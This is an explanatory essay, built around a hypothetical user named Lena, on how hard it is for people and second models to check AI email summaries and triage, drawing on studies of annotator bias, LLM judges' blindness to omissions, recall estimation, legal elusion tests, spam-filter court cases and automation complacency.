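By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people who label summaries for research apply this rule. They used four collections in which each summary had one overall human label, faithful or unfaithful. Five language models then rated every sentence separately, with 1 for faithful and 0 for unfaithful, and the researchers combined the ratings in two ways:

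strict score = the lowest sentence rating

average score = the sum of the ratings ÷ the number of sentences

A three-sentence summary with one false sentence gets a strict score of 0 and an average score of 0.67. If people apply the definition, their labels should follow the strict score more closely. The researchers use the term "averaging bias" for the tendency to follow the average score instead. This bias appeared in two collections, whichever of the five models did the rating. In the other two, it appeared with only three of the five models, so the evidence there is weaker.

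The models' mistakes could have produced the same pattern, because one wrong 0 makes the strict score zero but barely changes the average. To guard against this, the researchers labeled 492 sentences by hand and calculated how many mistakes the models could make before the comparison became unreliable. All five models made fewer mistakes than that.

Depending on the collection, between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had labeled faithful contained a sentence flagged by all five models. Zhang and colleagues also reread some of these summaries, and 61 of the 78 flagged sentences they checked were unfaithful. Some of these errors were stray website text, which matters less than a false claim. The same bias appeared within sentences, where a few correct details could outweigh a false one. A reader who checks Lena's summary might likewise confirm the printer, the deadline and Friday, and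 accept the whole summary.

Annotators can do better with help. Min and colleagues had two specialists review a sample of labels that crowd workers had given to summary sentences. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful sentences labeled correctly and the share of unfaithful sentences labeled correctly, so guessing scores 50%. In an earlier dataset, people had inspected a model's proposed labels, and the resulting labels scored 80%. In the new dataset, annotators had seen arguments for and against each sentence, with references to the relevant parts of the source, and their labels scored 93%. The datasets contain different summaries, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

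The annotators also agreed more about whether a summary included a given key fact than about whether a summary sentence was faithful to the source. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.79 on key facts and 0.58 on faithfulness. For meetings, which, like many email threads, involve several people, the faithfulness score was 0.50.

Doctors who answer patients have far more at stake than crowd workers. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether primary-care doctors would catch errors in replies drafted by AI. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 drafts in a simulation, and four of the drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled a medication's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed the urgent signs of a possible blood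 clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average doctor missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 doctors corrected all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, so for each error at least a fifth of the doctors changed something in the draft but left the error in. 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

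This simulation was small and tested replies, not summaries. Noticing the ketoacidosis also took medical knowledge, whereas Lena only has to compare two texts. But the doctors were experts with the patient's message in front of them, and they knew their job was to review the drafts. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no planted error, which may have made the doctors less careful, and a good email summarizer would have the same effect on its users. Most email users would also check far less carefully than the doctors because checking takes time.

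Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. So when people have the source, omissions may be no harder for them to catch than factual errors, though they miss many of both.

### A second model as checker

If people check summaries badly and slowly, a mail program could have a second model compare each summary with its thread. Two common options are an entailment checker and a model judge. An entailment checker is trained to estimate whether one text follows from another. It takes the thread and one statement from the summary, and returns the probability that the statement follows. "Joan will take the files on Friday" doesn't follow from "We can take the files on Friday, but only if I have the attached change form", so a good checker would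 give it a low probability. A model judge is a general language model instructed to compare the texts, give a verdict and explain it.

Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, built an AI judge that checks a summary's faithfulness one sentence at a time. To train it without human labels, they had a model rewrite documents to contradict the originals and then summarize the altered versions, which produced sentences that were probably false of the originals. They ran the judge on these and on faithful sentences, then trained it on the verdicts it got right. Across eight tests in seven languages, their best judge averaged 78.5% balanced accuracy, compared with 80% for a model eight times its size. On English news summaries, both reached about 87%.

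A checker with 80% accuracy would still raise many false alarms. Suppose it is right about 80% of faithful sentences and 80% of unfaithful ones, and that 50 of every 1,000 summary sentences are unfaithful. It would catch 40 of the 50, but it would also flag 190 of the 950 faithful sentences, so fewer than one in five of its warnings would be correct. Both judges were built on open models from 2024, and a leading model today should do better. Even with many false alarms, a checker like this could help Lena catch an invented $200 rush fee, which she would otherwise have to search for herself.

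### Why checkers miss omissions

Models have more trouble spotting missing text than added text, even in very simple cases. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models poems, lists of numbers and proposed changes to computer code, along with copies missing about a tenth of the lines, and asked which lines were gone. A short conventional program could do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. When lines from *Harry Potter* were instead inserted into the poems and code, the three models tested scored at least 86%, and nearly 99.5% on the poems.

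The researchers suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to other pieces. Unlike an inserted line, a deleted line leaves nothing for attention to connect to. To test this, they marked each gap with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 67% to 83%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%. The result fits the explanation, but markers wouldn't fix email summaries, because software would have to find the omissions before it could mark them. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better on this test.

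Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in a more realistic task. They studied AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation, and the AI models that check those notes. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one flaw. The flaw was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in the rest.

Eight versions of a judge, each using a GPT-family model, scored the notes against the transcript. They ranked the flawed copy below the sound one in 79% to 94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would score 50%. In real use, a judge has no sound copy for comparison. Among the versions with few enough false alarms to be practical, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the complete ones.

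Rewording the instructions barely helped, but changing the task did. The judge first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one appeared in the note. For Lena's thread, the judge would check whether the summary gives the Wednesday deadline for the form, instead of checking whether anything is missing. This is similar to the key-fact question that Min and colleagues' annotators found easier.

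With this method and more room to reason, the judge did much better, but it still caught only 36.9% of notes with a missing fact, and it flagged 6.2% of complete ones. The researchers have a commercial interest in such tools, but their own product's judge also did badly on omissions, ranking the flawed copy lower in only 52% of pairs.

Summaries are also hard to check because they are meant to leave things out. A checker that reported every missing fact would flag every summary, so it has to pick out the facts that matter. The detector in *OmitEHR* (2026) learns to do this for hospital records from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. It predicts which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include, then reports the ones that an AI summary doesn't cover. In a blinded review of 25 hospital admissions, the detector found an average of 5.6 omissions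 per summary that clinicians confirmed as meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a system built on a general language model. Few people write summaries of their own email threads, so a mail provider has no comparable archive to train a detector on.

Karkehabadi and colleagues avoid the question of importance by having someone choose the fact in advance. Their method changes that fact in the source and measures whether the summary becomes less probable:

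change = (average log-probability of the summary's tokens given the original source) − (the same average given the altered source)

Suppose the software changes "noon on Wednesday" to "noon on Tuesday" in Joan's email. The model should then assign a much lower probability to a summary that mentions Wednesday, but almost the same probability as before to one that omits the deadline. When given a random pair of summaries, one complete and one incomplete, the method identified the incomplete one 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 64% for the best conventional checker in the study. But harmless rewording of the source also affected the scores. After the researchers corrected a simpler version of the method for this, its accuracy fell from 71–78% to 59–62%. The method therefore depends partly on whether the summary repeats the source's exact words.

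### When two models make the same mistake

A second model helps most when it fails on different summaries from the first. There are several reasons to expect their failures to overlap.

A model that checks a summary may receive the same damaged text as the model that wrote it. If the software turns $4.27 into $427 before either model processes the email, the checker will find that the summary matches its source. The checker also can't detect that cancellation terms are missing if they were in a PDF that the software never opened.

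Models also learn from similar material, so a checker might share the summarizer's assumptions and miss the kind of silent inversion that Zahraei and colleagues found. Min and colleagues report a systematic bias when models assess their own summaries, which is a reason not to let a model check its own work.

Using a model from another company as the judge can help somewhat, but it may not be enough to catch omissions. When Fox and colleagues reran two of their judge designs with a Gemini model, it ranked the flawed note lower in 95% to 96% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 55% to 68% of pairs with a missing fact. With Gemini, one of the two designs became better at flagging single notes.

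Suppose a checker that missed 20% of errors in tests is given 100 bad summaries. It would let through 20 if it performed as it did in the tests. If half of the summaries are bad because of omissions, and the checker misses 90% of those and 20% of the rest, 55 get through: 45 with omissions and 10 with other errors. Developers have to test a checker on mistakes the summarizer makes in real threads, because a success rate measured on invented errors in news articles could be far too high.

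## How would a user find out what the triage left out?

If Lena doubts a summary, she can open the thread below it, but to check her assistant's triage she would have to search a large pile of mail without knowing which thread to open or whether any of them contained something she needed.

Suppose Lena gets 2,000 emails a month, and 40 of them matter. Her assistant shows her 100 emails, 38 of which matter, and leaves the other two important ones among the 1,900 it filters out. Its precision is 38% (38 of 100) and its recall is 95% (38 of 40). By reading the 100 emails, Lena can work out the precision but not the recall.

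A user who reads the 100 messages the assistant showed her can count 38 important ones. But those 100 messages would look the same whether the assistant had left out 2 other important messages or 20, so she can't tell from them how many she missed.

### Checking only the positive results

Medical researchers call a similar problem partial verification bias. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people for a disease, gives a biopsy to the 50 who test positive and sends the rest home. The biopsies show how many of the positive results were right, but not how many sick people tested negative. If the clinic uses only the biopsied patients to calculate the share of sick people the test detects (its sensitivity, the medical term for recall), it will get 100% however bad the test is, because everyone in that group tested positive. In practice, a few people with negative results also have a biopsy, perhaps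 because they have symptoms. The estimate then falls below 100%, but it is usually still too high.

Lena checks her mail in the same lopsided way. She reads whatever the assistant surfaces, but learns about a discarded message only if something alerts her to it, such as a sender calling to ask why she hasn't replied. If one sender calls this month, she knows of 38 important messages that the assistant surfaced and one that it discarded, so she would calculate a recall of 97% (38 of 39). She would get the same figure if the assistant had discarded 20 important messages and only one sender had called, though the true recall would be 66% (38 of 58).

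The senders who call also aren't typical of everyone whose email was left out. A supplier with an unpaid invoice will follow up with her, but someone who wants to give the theater a piano may offer it to a school instead.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a filter works, because people who don't check what it removed won't find the mistakes that might have given them a reason to check. In *The War Against Spam* (2007), Google researchers argued that their spam filter must be precise because users so rarely felt the need to check their spam folders for legitimate mail. Not everyone trusted their filters at the time. In Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008), 52% of more than 1,000 visitors to a computer security website said they regularly checked for misfiled messages, and only 12% said they never did, though visitors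 to such a site are probably more careful than most people.

### Reading a random sample

Lena could instead read some of the discarded messages at random. If she reads *n* of the 1,900, the chance that she misses both important ones is:

P(miss both) = (1,900 − *n*)/1,900 × (1,899 − *n*)/1,899

The first fraction is the chance that she leaves one of the important messages unread, and the second is the chance that she also misses the other, given that she missed the first. Their product is the chance that she misses both. To have an even chance of finding at least one, she needs to read about 557 messages, which lowers the product to 0.5. To have a 95% chance, she needs to read about 1,475, or more than three quarters of the pile, which lowers it to 0.05. At ten seconds per message, the smaller sample would take about an hour and a half and the larger one about four hours. Reading the entire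 pile would take a little over five hours.

Suppose she reads 300 discarded messages and finds nothing important. This is the likely result, since a sample of that size has a 71% chance of missing both important messages. She can use a statistical shortcut called the rule of three to judge how much a clean sample should reassure her. If a random sample of *n* items contains no cases of something, the true rate is probably no higher than about 3/*n*.

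The rule comes from asking how common important messages could be without one turning up:

- If a share *p* of the pile is important, the chance that 300 random messages are all unimportant is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.
- Set this chance to 5%, so that any higher rate would have produced at least one important message in more than 95% of such samples.
- Taking logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
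- For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/300, or 1%.

One percent of 1,900 is 19 messages. If the assistant surfaced 38 important messages and discarded 19, its recall is 38/57, or 67%. The rule assumes the pile is much larger than the sample. An exact calculation for a pile of 1,900 gives 17 messages and a recall of 69%, only slightly higher.

So after spending 50 minutes reading discarded mail and finding nothing important, Lena can conclude only that her assistant probably catches at least two thirds of her important messages. If she had read only 100 discards and found nothing important, the limit would be 3%, or 57 messages, and recall could be as low as 40%. She could spread the reading over several months, and an assistant could pick the random messages for her, but she would still need to read the same number. If the provider changed the model in the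 meantime, her earlier samples wouldn't measure the new one.

### What Google measured in 2010

Measuring recall for a user is difficult even for a mail provider, which has far more data than any one user. Google's experience with Priority Inbox, an earlier triage feature, shows why. Aberdeen (2010) announced the feature in *Email overload?*, and it was meant to help Gmail users work out what they needed to read and answer. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, explains how it ranked messages and how well it did.

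Priority Inbox counted a message as important if the user acted on it within a certain time, for instance by opening or answering it, so users didn't have to label their mail. A statistical model predicted whether the user would do so from hundreds of signals, such as how much of the sender's earlier mail the user had read. By this definition of importance, the system classified about 80% of messages correctly, give or take five percentage points.

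A user can't work out recall from an accuracy figure like this, because it counts correct decisions about important and unimportant mail together. Lena's assistant makes the right decision on 1,936 of her 2,000 messages, an accuracy of 96.8%. If it surfaced nothing, it would be right about the 1,960 unimportant messages, and its accuracy would be 98%.

Google's measure of importance also depended partly on the ranking it was supposed to test. If a user had a chance to see a message but did nothing, the system treated it as unimportant. So if she overlooked an urgent email because Priority Inbox had ranked it low, the system would count her inaction as evidence that the ranking was right. Aberdeen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of presentation bias and estimate that it raised measured accuracy by 2 or 3% for active users of the feature.

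"The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox" also reports that the false negative rate, for important messages marked unimportant, was three to four times the false positive rate. Many of these may not have been real misses, since people often open mail they would admit is unimportant. Users' manual corrections were a more direct measure of what they wanted. On 160,000 messages that users had marked themselves, the error rate was 45% with a single model shared by everyone, and 31% once the system had a model and a threshold for each person. But people mostly correct mistakes, so these rates are much higher than the rates for ordinary mail.

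Among Google employees with similar amounts of mail, those who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading email and 13% less time reading unimportant email. They were also more confident about archiving or deleting messages in bulk. That confidence is useful if the system flags nearly all important mail, but otherwise it makes the messages the system missed harder to recover.

These results are old, and a current language model can recognize a request in a message's text, which should help it catch important mail that the 2010 system would have missed. But a provider that judges the new model by what users open and answer will face the same presentation bias.

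### Lawyers who thought they had found most of it

Lawyers have long had to worry about recall. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search a huge collection of emails and other files for relevant documents, and missing some can damage its case or breach its obligations to the other side. Law firms therefore used software to select documents for review decades before AI email assistants existed.

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested how well this worked in the defense of a large corporate lawsuit. The database held almost 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages). Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches using STAIRS, an IBM program that looked for words and combinations of words. The lawyers read the results and asked for more searches until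 they stated in writing that they were satisfied. They had agreed beforehand that finding at least 75% of the relevant documents was essential to the defense.

The lawyers were astonished when the researchers measured the results of 40 requests. On average, 79% of the documents retrieved were relevant, but the searches had found only 20% of all the relevant documents. That share ranged from 2.8% to 78.7% across individual requests.

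Blair and Maron looked for the missing documents by sampling parts of the database where they expected to find relevant ones. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they came from outside the original search results. A random sample of manageable size from the whole database would have been little use for estimating recall, because for most requests fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant. Their method could miss relevant documents elsewhere, so the true recall may have been even lower than 20%.

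Many searches failed because people used different words for the same thing. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but some documents called it an "incident" or a "difficulty", especially if the writer might have been at fault. The minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. In another search, the researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing the different names used for one technical subject, and stopped only because they ran out of time.

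This may be a problem with keyword searches rather than with modern AI. Salton (1986) suggested that better word weighting might have improved the results, although he regarded STAIRS as typical of the systems then in use. A language model should have little trouble connecting "accident" with "incident". High recall was also possible without a language model, given enough human work. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) describes a University of Waterloo team that searched for an average of 2.1 hours per topic, examined 13,064 documents in all, and achieved an average recall of 80%.

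The lawyers' confidence is therefore more relevant than the 20% figure, which doesn't show how much mail a modern assistant misses. They knew the case well and could ask for as many searches as they liked, yet they mistakenly believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron point out that the lawyers had seen only what the searches retrieved, most of which was relevant. The lawyers could reliably recognize an important document, but nobody could remember 350,000 pages well enough to notice what was missing. Lena, too, would recognize the printer's change form as important if she saw it, but she can't list the emails she hasn't read.

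The researchers also tested whether the lawyers were mistaking high precision for high recall. Searches that satisfied the lawyers immediately had an average precision of 85.4%, compared with 79% for all searches. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that good results made the lawyers overconfident, though they may have.

Lena could borrow the researchers' method and look where a missed message is most likely to be. She might search her discarded mail for "deadline" or "invoice", or for people she has answered before. This will usually find a mistake faster than checking a random sample. But if she finds nothing, she can't conclude that the triage discarded nothing important, because an important message might come from a stranger or contain "by Wednesday" instead of "deadline".

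### Elusion tests

Lawyers now have a standard way of checking what their software discards. In a common form of review, the software ranks documents by how likely they are to be relevant. People read those at the top, and the software uses their decisions to rank the rest again. When few relevant documents are still turning up, the team stops. It then tests the documents that nobody has read by taking a random sample and counting how many are relevant. Lawyers call this an elusion test, as ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* explains. (ACEDS is an association for specialists in electronic evidence.) The result gives an estimate of recall:

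estimated recall = relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + unread documents × share of the sample that is relevant)

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a 2026 article by Douglas Forrest, works through an invented case with 5 million documents. Reviewers have marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and nobody has read the other 4 million. In a sample of 2,000 unread documents, 40 (2%) are relevant, which suggests that 80,000 of the unread documents are relevant. The reviewers have therefore found an estimated 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, a recall of 76%.

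But this assumes that the reviewers made no mistakes. In the same example, samples of 500 documents from each of the two piles they read show that 10% of the documents marked relevant are not, and that 40% of those marked irrelevant are relevant. The reviewers therefore found 225,000 relevant documents and wrongly rejected 300,000, while another 80,000 relevant documents went unread. Recall is now 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

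Forrest advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit when courts require stricter tests, and he chose the numbers to make a point. But he also cites real cases with large gaps. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, an elusion test gave a recall of 100% because a sample of the documents the software discarded contained nothing relevant. When an expert reviewed a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the earlier review had classified each document, recall was 64%. Reviewers had read some of the missing documents and marked them as irrelevant, so those documents weren't in the pile the elusion test sampled.

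Email triage has similar gaps. A sample of the Primary-tab messages that Gmail's AI Inbox passed over would miss a school notice filed under Updates. It would also miss a message that AI Inbox surfaced but summarized so blandly that Lena ignored it. To measure how much important mail reaches her, she would have to sample everything that arrived.

### What a law firm can afford

In Forrest's example, the three samples total 3,000 documents, which is a lot to read but only 0.06% of the collection. Lena learned less from her 300 messages, even though they were 16% of her discard pile.

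This is partly because the size of a random sample matters much more than the share of the pile it covers. In both cases, finding no missed items in a random sample of 300 limits the rate of missed items to about 1%. In the lawsuit, 1% of the unread pile is 40,000 documents, compared with the 250,000 that the reviewers found. If we ignore the reviewers' own mistakes, recall is at least 86%. For Lena, 1% of the pile is 19 messages, compared with the 38 that the assistant surfaced, so recall could be as low as 67%. She gets a weaker guarantee from the same amount of reading because important messages make up such a small part of her mail.

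A law firm can also pay people to do the reading and divide the cost among clients who have a great deal at stake. Blair and Maron needed two researchers, six support staff, six months and almost half a million dollars to evaluate one database. Large companies may consider this a reasonable price for evidence in a lawsuit, but nobody would spend that much to check one person's inbox.

The other side in a lawsuit also has a reason to demand proof. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023), a patent case, the parties disagreed about whether one of them had handed over all its relevant emails. According to Sidley, a law firm, a court-appointed expert worked with them on an order that required the plaintiff to redo some of its work and carry out an elusion test. ACEDS reports that in 2025 the judge in a case about insulin prices rejected a defendant's plan to rely only on an elusion test as inadequate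 and ordered sampling from the full collection. Lena can't get a court order making her email provider run these checks, and most of the people whose messages it discards will never find out.

### When a filter hides a court's email

Lawyers have also missed important emails because of bad filters. In *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017), a Florida District Court of Appeal considered a utility that missed its chance to appeal because its lawyers had apparently never seen an email. In March 2014, a lower court ordered the utility to pay the other side's legal fees. The amount was as high as $1,000,000, according to the lawyers' insurer LMICK in *Failure to Risk Manage Spam Email Costs Firm Opportunity to Appeal*. The court clerk emailed the order to the utility's law firm, Odom & Barlow. The firm said it learned of the order only after the time to appeal had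 run out, and asked the court to reissue it so that the deadline would restart.

Records showed that the firm's server had accepted the email. The firm had set up its spam filter to permanently delete suspicious messages without alerting anyone. Its IT consultant had warned that the filter was unreliable and might delete legitimate mail, but the firm didn't want to pay for a better service. It also kept no email logs or backups, so the experts couldn't be certain what had happened to the message.

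The appeal court upheld the decision not to reissue the order. It held that the lower court could reasonably find that Odom & Barlow had knowingly used a defective system to save money, which isn't an excusable mistake. It also noted that the opposing lawyers had a paralegal check the court's website every three weeks. If the firm had done that, it would have found out about the order in time. Instead, it learned of it when the same paralegal asked why the fees hadn't been paid.

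The second case, *Pace v. United Services Automobile Association* (2007), began with complaints about pornographic spam at a Colorado law firm. On 21 May, the firm's IT administrator made its filter stricter, according to ABC News' *Overzealous Spam Filter Proves Costly for Lawyers*. The filter then blocked a notice of a settlement conference on 30 May, and the lawyers missed the conference. The court ordered them to pay the other side's costs, which were expected to come to several thousand dollars, according to ABA Journal's *Court Fines Law Firm Over Spam Filter*. The judge observed in the order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *But Your Honor, the Spam Filter Ate Your Message*, that the firm could easily have whitelisted the court's domain so that its messages would always get through.

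Neither court accepted the filter's mistake as an excuse. But both cases involved lawyers, who have a duty to follow their own cases, so a court might be more forgiving to a private person whose assistant hid a bill.

The cases also suggest two checks that don't involve reading discarded mail. A whitelist protects messages from senders the user already knows are important. It won't help with new senders, and someone has to keep it up to date, which is why the technology chief of another law firm avoided whitelists, he told ABC News. His firm instead set its filters to let through more spam than other businesses would accept, so that it would lose fewer legitimate messages.

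The other check is to look for the same information somewhere else, as the paralegal did. Lena can log in to the printer's website to see whether an invoice is due. If she finds one that never appeared on her list, she has found something the triage missed without searching the pile. This works for bills and court orders, which usually leave a record outside the inbox, but not for Owen's request that she ask Ruth to read a form.

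### Whose messages go missing?

Even a correct recall figure can hide poor recall for some senders. Suppose 36 of Lena's 40 important messages come from people she has emailed before, and 4 come from strangers. If the two messages the assistant missed were both from strangers, its overall recall is still 95%, but its recall is 100% for people she has emailed before and only 50% for strangers.

There is some reason to expect a gap like this. Priority Inbox used a person's history with each sender as a signal, and a new sender has no history. A language model can judge a stranger's email by its content, but it may also consider who the stranger appears to be. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) tested whether models do this when they have to choose between people who send the same request.

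The researchers told five models to act as a professor who could grant only one of two requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a copy of the professor's CV. The two requesters held the same academic position, but one came from a country in the Global North and the other from one in the Global South. These categories broadly separate richer and poorer regions, although the Global South list also included wealthy countries such as Qatar and Singapore. The researchers paired each of 32 northern countries with each of 80 southern ones and presented every pair in both orders. With three kinds of request, four academic positions and five models, this came to 307,200 prompts.

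The table shows how often each model chose the person from the Global South, and the researchers' estimate of how often it would do so if both countries had the same income per person. The two columns average over the order of the names in different ways, so small differences between them don't mean much.

| Model | Chose the person from the Global South | Estimate for countries with equal income |
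|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 11–13% |

The three large models mostly favored people from poorer countries, whatever the region. When one southern country was ten times richer than another, the odds that one of these models would choose someone from the richer country were nine to ten times lower. The two small models preferred the Global North even when incomes were equal. This could matter for email because small models can run on a phone or laptop, so they are an obvious choice for a private assistant. But the study can't show whether size, training data or safety training caused the difference.

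In a second experiment, the models chose among an undergraduate, a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher and a tenured professor from the same country. GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in all but one of 1,568 decisions. Claude usually did so for articles and datasets, but chose the tenured professor 72.7% of the time when the request was for a CV. GPT-4o and Gemma never chose the undergraduate, and the other three models did so in 1.9% to 12.4% of decisions. The preference for PhD candidates may look stronger than it was because the PhD candidate was described as "conducting dissertation research", while the two senior academics had no stated purpose.

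The study asked models to decide who should get something scarce, not which emails a user should see, so we can't use its percentages to estimate how much mail from any group an assistant would hide. The requests also differed only in the sender, whereas real emails give a model much more information. AlDahoul and colleagues leave open whether the models would still consider nationality if they had other relevant information.

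The researchers' method for finding these preferences is still useful to anyone testing a triage system. In a pilot study, they gave each model one request at a time, and every model approved every request. The preferences appeared only when the models had to choose between requests. An assistant that judges each email separately might therefore treat senders equally, while one that picks the day's ten most important emails might not. If Lena sent herself two test messages from different senders on different days, and the assistant surfaced both, she still wouldn't know which one it would choose on a busy morning.

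The order of the options also mattered. Across the five models, listing the person from the Global South first multiplied the odds of that person being chosen by 4.5. The effect was strongest in Llama, which picked the first person in 75% of its decisions. If a triage model also favors the first option, a message's chance of reaching Lena could depend on its position in the list the software gives the model.

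## Why do users rarely open the original message?

Lena could have found out about the signed form by scrolling down and reading five short emails. An email summary should be easier to check than most AI output because the source message is in the same mailbox, usually a tap or two away, but this only helps people who open the message. The best data on how often people go from an AI summary to its source comes from web search, where they rarely do.

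### Clicks in Google Search

In 2024 Google began placing AI summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing data that 900 US adults agreed to share. The data covered nearly 69,000 searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* reports that when a summary appeared, people clicked one of its source links in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits without a summary.

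The Decoder's headline gives the figure as 1% of users, but it is 1% of visits. If every user clicked once in every hundred visits, the rate would still be 1%. The gap between 8% and 15% may not be entirely due to the summaries, because Google doesn't show one for every search, and the questions that get one may be those that people can settle without visiting a website.

Email users may well check the original more often than search users do. An email comes from a person who may expect an answer, whereas someone who searches for the boiling point of ethanol wants the number and doesn't care who published it. Email users can also open a thread without leaving for an unfamiliar website. But an email summary usually has only a subject line and a sender's name beside it, while a search summary appears above other results that might contradict it.

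### What the email logs show

No published study seems to have measured how often people open an email after reading an AI summary of it. The closest evidence is *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment that tracked 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of them chosen at random to receive Microsoft's Copilot.

Before the experiment, the workers opened an average of 158 emails a week. Access to Copilot lowered this by about 7. Among people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimated drop was 21, or 14%. Their time on email also fell by 3.6 hours a week, from an average of 11.7. Dillon and colleagues consider the drop in opened emails unsurprising if Copilot was summarizing them.

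But the researchers didn't see any content, so they couldn't tell from the logs whether those 21 emails were newsletters or contracts. They also couldn't tell how much people read of the emails they opened. If someone opened a thread, read the summary at the top and moved on, the software would still have recorded the email as opened.

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the first report on the experiment, suggested that Copilot was helping people triage their mail and not making them inattentive, because workers who had it replied to about as many conversations as before, and slightly faster. Reply counts are only a rough test of this, though. In that report, Copilot users replied to 0.56 fewer conversations a week, a small but statistically significant drop. In the later version, which covered more firms, the estimate was 0.24 fewer and could have been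 chance, but the margin of error still included a drop of almost one a week. Many important emails also don't call for a reply. If Joan had written only to say that the press would close early on Wednesday, Lena could have missed the message without lowering her reply count.

### Watching a system that usually works

Research on automation complacency began long before AI email, much of it in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that alerted them to events requiring a response, but it occasionally missed one. When it did, these volunteers were more likely to miss the event than people who had no aid, although the gauges in front of them showed what was happening. Psychologists call this an error of omission, a failure to act because the system gave no prompt. Parasuraman and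 Manzey's review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), reports that experts are susceptible as well as beginners, especially when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for most people reading email.

A recent trial found the same kind of error in people sorting email. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent that examines emails employees have reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick them into giving up passwords or money) and labels each one malicious or not. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. Security analysts each judged 25 real emails, 5 of them malicious. A group of 52 worked without the agent, and a group of 56 saw its verdict on each email with a short explanation. In each set of 25, Bono changed the agent's verdict on one malicious email to "not malicious" and attached a plausible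 reason.

Analysts who saw the agent's false "not malicious" verdict missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those without the agent. Both groups could look at the same screenshots, text and attachments, and both earned four times as many points for catching a malicious email as for clearing a harmless one. Bono had told the analysts with the agent that about 5% of its "not malicious" verdicts were wrong.

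An alarm from the agent made the analysts look more closely, and an all-clear made them more likely to miss a threat. They spent 53% more time on each malicious email than analysts without the agent. They also didn't simply agree with whatever the agent said. When it wrongly labeled a harmless email malicious, 54% of them made the same mistake, compared with 48% of analysts without it, and the difference could be chance. A summary such as "Deadline extended to Friday; team agreed" has the same effect as an all-clear, and so does a morning brief that doesn't mention Joan.

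Each analyst saw only one of these planted all-clears, and looking for phishing isn't the same as looking for a deadline. But the analysts were professionals whose only job during the trial was to check email. Lena probably has less time to check her summaries, since she reads them between meetings.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also get worse at finding something when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed a far larger share of the tools when few images contained one than when half of them did. After many images without a tool, people stop searching each new image sooner.

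This effect may account for part of Bono's result. The analysts without the agent saw their emails in random order, so malicious emails, about one in five, were spread throughout. The analysts with the agent first saw the emails it had labeled malicious. Of the 20 emails left, only the one the agent had mislabeled was malicious. By the time they reached it, they might have seen a dozen or more harmless emails in a row.

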